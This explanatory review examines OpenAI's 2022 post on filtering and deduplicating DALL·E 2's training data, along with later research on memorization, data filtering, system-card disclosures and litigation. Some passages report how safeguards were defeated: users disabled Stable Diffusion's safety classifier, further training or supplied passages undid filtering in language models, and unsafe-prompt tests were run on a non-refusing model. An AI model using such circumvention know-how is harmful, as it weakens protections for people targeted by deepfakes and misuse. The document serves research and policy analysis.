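Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* for why models copy some duplicated images and not others. They examined about 50 groups of near-duplicates from LAION-2B, each with at least 250 images. An early version of Stable Diffusion copied images from some of these groups, but only where the captions within the group were also similar.

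They then tested this by training Stable Diffusion further on small datasets in which they controlled the duplication. More duplication led to more copying when every copy of an image had the same caption, but to less copying when the captions differed. Somepalli and colleagues compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model's memory. If a hundred copies of a clock all have the caption "blue wall clock, model 7", the model can learn to produce that clock from that caption, but the connection is weaker if each copy has a different caption.

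This could explain why OpenAI's model copied so few of the images that had near-duplicates, though OpenAI did not report whether the copied images shared captions. Webster likewise found that the images Stable Diffusion copied shared captions with their duplicates more often than other highly duplicated images did. Developers could also try to reduce copying by varying the captions of the clock images instead of removing the images, which might let the model learn more from them. In the experiments, however, varying the captions somewhat reduced image quality at high levels of duplication.

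Somepalli and colleagues also ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had deduplicated training data, and found possible copies in about 1.2% of the images. This rate is not directly comparable with the result of OpenAI's search of 50,000 images, where it would correspond to about 600 copies, because it includes partial copies and some false alarms caused by simple textures. It also leaves out any copies of the roughly 60% of the training data that the researchers did not search. The result is good evidence that a deduplicated model can still copy, but it does not reliably show how often the model produces a near-exact copy.

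### Why diffusion models memorize

Recent theoretical work addresses the opposite question of why these models produce anything new. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a sufficiently powerful diffusion model that learned to remove noise perfectly would generate only training images. Its guess at the image under the noise would always be based on the training images, and would settle on one of them as the noise decreased.

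Real models do not reach this perfect solution. They may be too small to store their training data, but *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows that even models with ample capacity first learn general patterns and only later begin to memorize. Memorization starts later when there is more training data. Stopping the training in time should therefore prevent much of the copying, but a model may memorize an image that occurs hundreds of times long before it memorizes the others.

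*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) examined duplication in theory and in an experiment on CIFAR-10. The model memorized the duplicated images but still generalized from the rest. OpenAI had similarly found a few hundred copies among tens of thousands of apparently new images. There is no complete theory yet. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, write that researchers have proposed explanations based on capacity, the training process and the model's architecture, but it remains unclear how these interact. OpenAI had also cautioned that deduplication does not fully explain why models memorize.

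### Memorization in court

The High Court in London considered the issue in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025), which the photo agency Getty brought over Stable Diffusion. According to the agreed technical primer, the main cause of memorization is presumed to be duplication, either because the data contains repeated images or because the developers train on the same images for too long. The primer also lists outliers, images that do not fit the patterns in the others, as a contributing cause. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to its training images.

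This did not help Getty much. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because there was no evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about copied outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. The judge, Joanna Smith, found no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's works. Getty still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy, but Smith rejected this on the ground that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

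Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, considers the arguments about memorization underdeveloped and the finding specific to this model in its *Getty Images v Stability AI*, so another case could end differently. A commentary on the technology law blog TechnoLlama, also titled *Getty Images v Stability AI*, argues that memorization matters legally only when a model can output a copy of a particular work. On that view, deduplication reduces a developer's legal risk by making such outputs rarer. It does not settle whether the developer was allowed to train on the images.

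Higher courts may still disagree with Smith. Getty was due to argue its appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. In the United States, artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies over their image generators. The judge has postponed the summary judgment hearing to September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

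## How the post was received and used

Press coverage in the summer of 2022 was light and mostly retold OpenAI's findings, leading with the gender bias. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* added that the company "runs into unexpected side effects". The article was mostly accurate but stated two points more strongly than OpenAI had. OpenAI wrote that its filtered model "generally produced less" explicit content, which The Decoder changed to "significantly less". OpenAI also suggested that women might appear in sexualized contexts more often even if the data showed about as many women as men. The Decoder reported the equal numbers as fact, though OpenAI had given no such count.

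In a July explainer, Bouchard compared filtering to not teaching a child to fight, which helps but is "far from a perfect fix". He was more confident about deduplication, which he called an easy and reliable fix, while OpenAI had called it only a good first step. Neither article questioned the evidence, and there is little independent criticism of the post itself. Critics mostly objected to OpenAI's later rewriting of users' prompts, or to its decision to build and publicize such a model at all.

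### What later developers took from it

Developers made more use of the post. The 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3 cites it as Nichol (2022) in a passage headed "Pre-Training Mitigations", which combines filtering with cluster-based deduplication but leaves out reweighting. Filtering out sexual images could remove a disproportionate number of images of women from any developer's training data, so a team that copies only these two methods may leave that imbalance uncorrected.

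OpenAI extended the same filters for DALL·E 3 in 2023, but loosened the thresholds on the broad ones. Despite this filtering, an early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content. OpenAI therefore added, among other safeguards, a classifier that checks finished images, and published its error rates.

Those rates show that a classifier's recall can vary widely between test sets. The first version caught 73.5% of the unsafe images in a set from early users, but only one of 64 difficult images, many of which were harmless except for a small area. OpenAI then cleaned up the training labels and made new examples by pasting sexual images into a small, randomly chosen area of innocent ones. With these and other changes, the classifier caught 93.9% of the unsafe images in the first set and 50 of the 64 difficult ones. OpenAI never published a comparable test of the filters it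 ran on DALL·E 2's training data, so they may have had a similar weakness.

### How much OpenAI now discloses

OpenAI's later system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, contain much less about training data. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator, covers the subject in one short paragraph that mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The same sentence appears in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for an image model released in September 2026, along with a line about reducing personal information in the data.

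| Model | Filtering method | Share of data removed | Side effects of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Explained step by step | About 5% by filters, almost 25% by deduplication | Caption counts and a comparison of image quality |
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Changes since DALL·E 2 | Not given | Bias discussed without figures |
| Sora 2 (2025) | General statement | Not given | Not given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (2026) | General statement | Not given | Not given |

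OpenAI has since released Images 2.6. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. By comparison, DALL·E 2's users made 3 million images in six weeks.

The newer cards give more information about blocking. In tests with prompts designed to elicit unsafe content, OpenAI found that Sora 2's safeguards stopped 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category. The rate was lowest for violence and gore and highest for self-harm. For the main version of Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of such prompts led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. That difference could be due to chance.

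These results describe the whole system, so they cannot show what filtering the training data contributed. OpenAI ran the Sora 2 test on videos from a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The test needed unsafe videos to measure how many the safeguards stop, so the model could evidently still make them.

When a model runs only on OpenAI's servers, users may reasonably care more about which images they see than about which safeguard blocked the rest. But testing which images are blocked will not show whether a training-data filter has removed women from the model's images of executives. OpenAI found this effect in 2022 by comparing models and counting captions.

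*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists several companies that mention filtering their language models' data, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. None gives precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged success. OpenAI's 2022 post describes fairly well how the company filtered its data and how much it removed, which makes the post unusually open even now.

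### Is forgetting harder than not learning?

Researchers have since used language models to test OpenAI's reason for removing too many images, that a model learns more easily than it forgets.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and measured this with multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous knowledge. A program first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", and cleared about 92% of documents with little computation. A classifier could then assess the rest. Like OpenAI, the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main dataset.

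In the harder form of the test, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On subjects unrelated to biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Even further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid that suppression.

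This is strong evidence that forgetting is harder, at least for specialized facts. It also casts some doubt on the other half of OpenAI's reasoning, that developers can easily restore what an over-broad filter removes. If 305 million tokens could not fully restore the biology, a little extra training may not restore harmless material either. OpenAI had far more data and computing power than a typical attacker, so it could probably have repaired the loss, but doing so might have taken a lot of both.

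The protection has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, since the dataset they used, including its tests, cost its creators over $200,000. The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second defence, added after training, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together.

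Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on datasets of equal size, one unfiltered and one with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. The researchers left open whether further training could reverse the effect.

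Chen and colleagues also found a problem relevant to OpenAI's classifiers. They had no labelled documents, so they tested most of their classifiers on examples written by a language model. The best one scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But when they added it as a second stage to their filter for real data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. A classifier's score on labelled examples can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a model. For this reason, OpenAI was right to train both a filtered and an unfiltered model, though it reported the result vaguely.

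Filtering may become more effective as models grow. *Deep Ignorance* tested one model size, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares several, using medicine as the test subject and filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering had the same effect on medical text as cutting training computation by a factor of about 7,000. The effect was smaller in smaller models.

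Results for toxic language are less encouraging. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful text as one step in a broader method. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the resulting models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. They also cite findings that filtering sometimes made models easier to trick with prompts, even after safety training. They tentatively suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not against general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge.

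### What carries over to images

None of these experiments involved an image generator, so applying them to DALL·E 2 takes some guesswork. Nudity seems closer to precise knowledge, because a model that has seen almost no naked bodies lacks the details needed to draw one. Violence may be closer to a general tendency, because a model can assemble it from harmless parts, such as a person lying on the ground and a red liquid. If so, OpenAI's filter should have worked better against sexual images than against violent ones. OpenAI reported a single result for both, so this remains untested.

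The finding about supplied passages has a fairly direct parallel in image editing, where someone who uploads a photograph gives the model visual details that may be missing from its training data. For Images 2.5, OpenAI checks uploaded images as well as prompts, which makes sense whether or not it filtered the training data well.

### Criticisms and replies

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's work because the company did not release the data, classifiers or models. This matters most for claims the post gives no numbers for, such as the drop in explicit images. It matters less for the methods, which Stable Diffusion 3's developers could adapt from a description, and for the link between duplicates and copying, which other researchers confirmed on public models.

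OpenAI had some reason not to publish the original dataset, since that would have spread the violent and sexual images it wanted to remove. But it could have released more. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, code and training data, and withheld the text that their filter had removed. OpenAI could at least have published the classifiers' error rates and the caption counts for more words without exposing any images.

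Other critics accepted that the safeguards worked. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* (2022), Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that one company's precautions fail once others release similar models without them. Less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, anyone could download Stable Diffusion. It came with a classifier to catch unsafe images, but users could switch it off. People soon used the model to make realistic pornography, and Reddit banned several forums for breaking its rules on intimate images made without consent.

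Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL·E 2 to produce particularly offensive content. They had seen users report that prompts such as "transparent swimsuit" failed and often got them banned. This evidence is anecdotal and reflects the combined effect of ten precautions, including prompt filters, account bans and the choice of training data. It suggests that pre-training mitigations helped, but nobody can tell how much.

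Their essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where some readers disagreed. One argued that if OpenAI had not built such a model, someone else would have. Casper and colleagues replied that a delay would still have given regulators and safety researchers time to prepare. Other readers pointed out that people also misuse cameras and Photoshop, and that the law could punish harmful uses without discouraging the technology. The authors said they did not want a ban, but doubted that the entertainment value of image generators outweighed the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes. The disagreement remained largely unresolved because neither side had good figures for the benefits or the harms.

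The argument is mainly about OpenAI's decision to develop DALL·E 2 and publish how it worked. It applies less to the post on training data, because a company that copies a model can also copy its safety methods. Stability AI's developers did this for Stable Diffusion 3, but by then the first version of Stable Diffusion had been available for well over a year, and nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

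Filtering also has an advantage over the safeguard that Stable Diffusion's users switched off, because it shapes the model itself and leaves no separate component to remove. Casper later co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, which tested filtering for this purpose. But image models may be easier to retrain. Casper and colleagues noted that a tool called DreamBooth could train an image generator to depict a particular person from three to five pictures. That generator could already draw people, so the example does not show how many pictures it would take to restore a whole category that a filter had removed.

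### A finding remembered backwards

The post's finding about gender bias attracted the most attention in 2022, but at least one later paper reverses it. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) summarize the filtering, reweighting and deduplication of DALL·E 2's data, and write that after filtering, the dataset might be "more skewed toward presenting women". OpenAI had found that its filters removed proportionally more images of women.

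The mistake may have come from hurried summarising. OpenAI had written that the original data might be "biased toward presenting women in more sexualized contexts", and someone summarising this quickly could easily drop "in more sexualized contexts". OpenAI's passage on reweighting may also have contributed. It swaps the earlier figures for "man" and "woman", apparently by mistake, so a reader who saw only that passage would conclude that filtering had favoured women.

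The error does not affect Tian and colleagues' comparison of how DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL depict disabled people. Given the prompt "photo of a person with a disability", both models tended to produce images resembling their pictures of people with impaired mobility, and this tendency was stronger in Stable Diffusion XL. An automatic analysis rated Stable Diffusion XL's images about mental disorders as more negative than DALL·E 3's, but human judges found the opposite. OpenAI's 2022 post reports no caption counts for words about disability, so nobody outside the company knows whether its filters removed images of disabled people at a different rate from images of other people.
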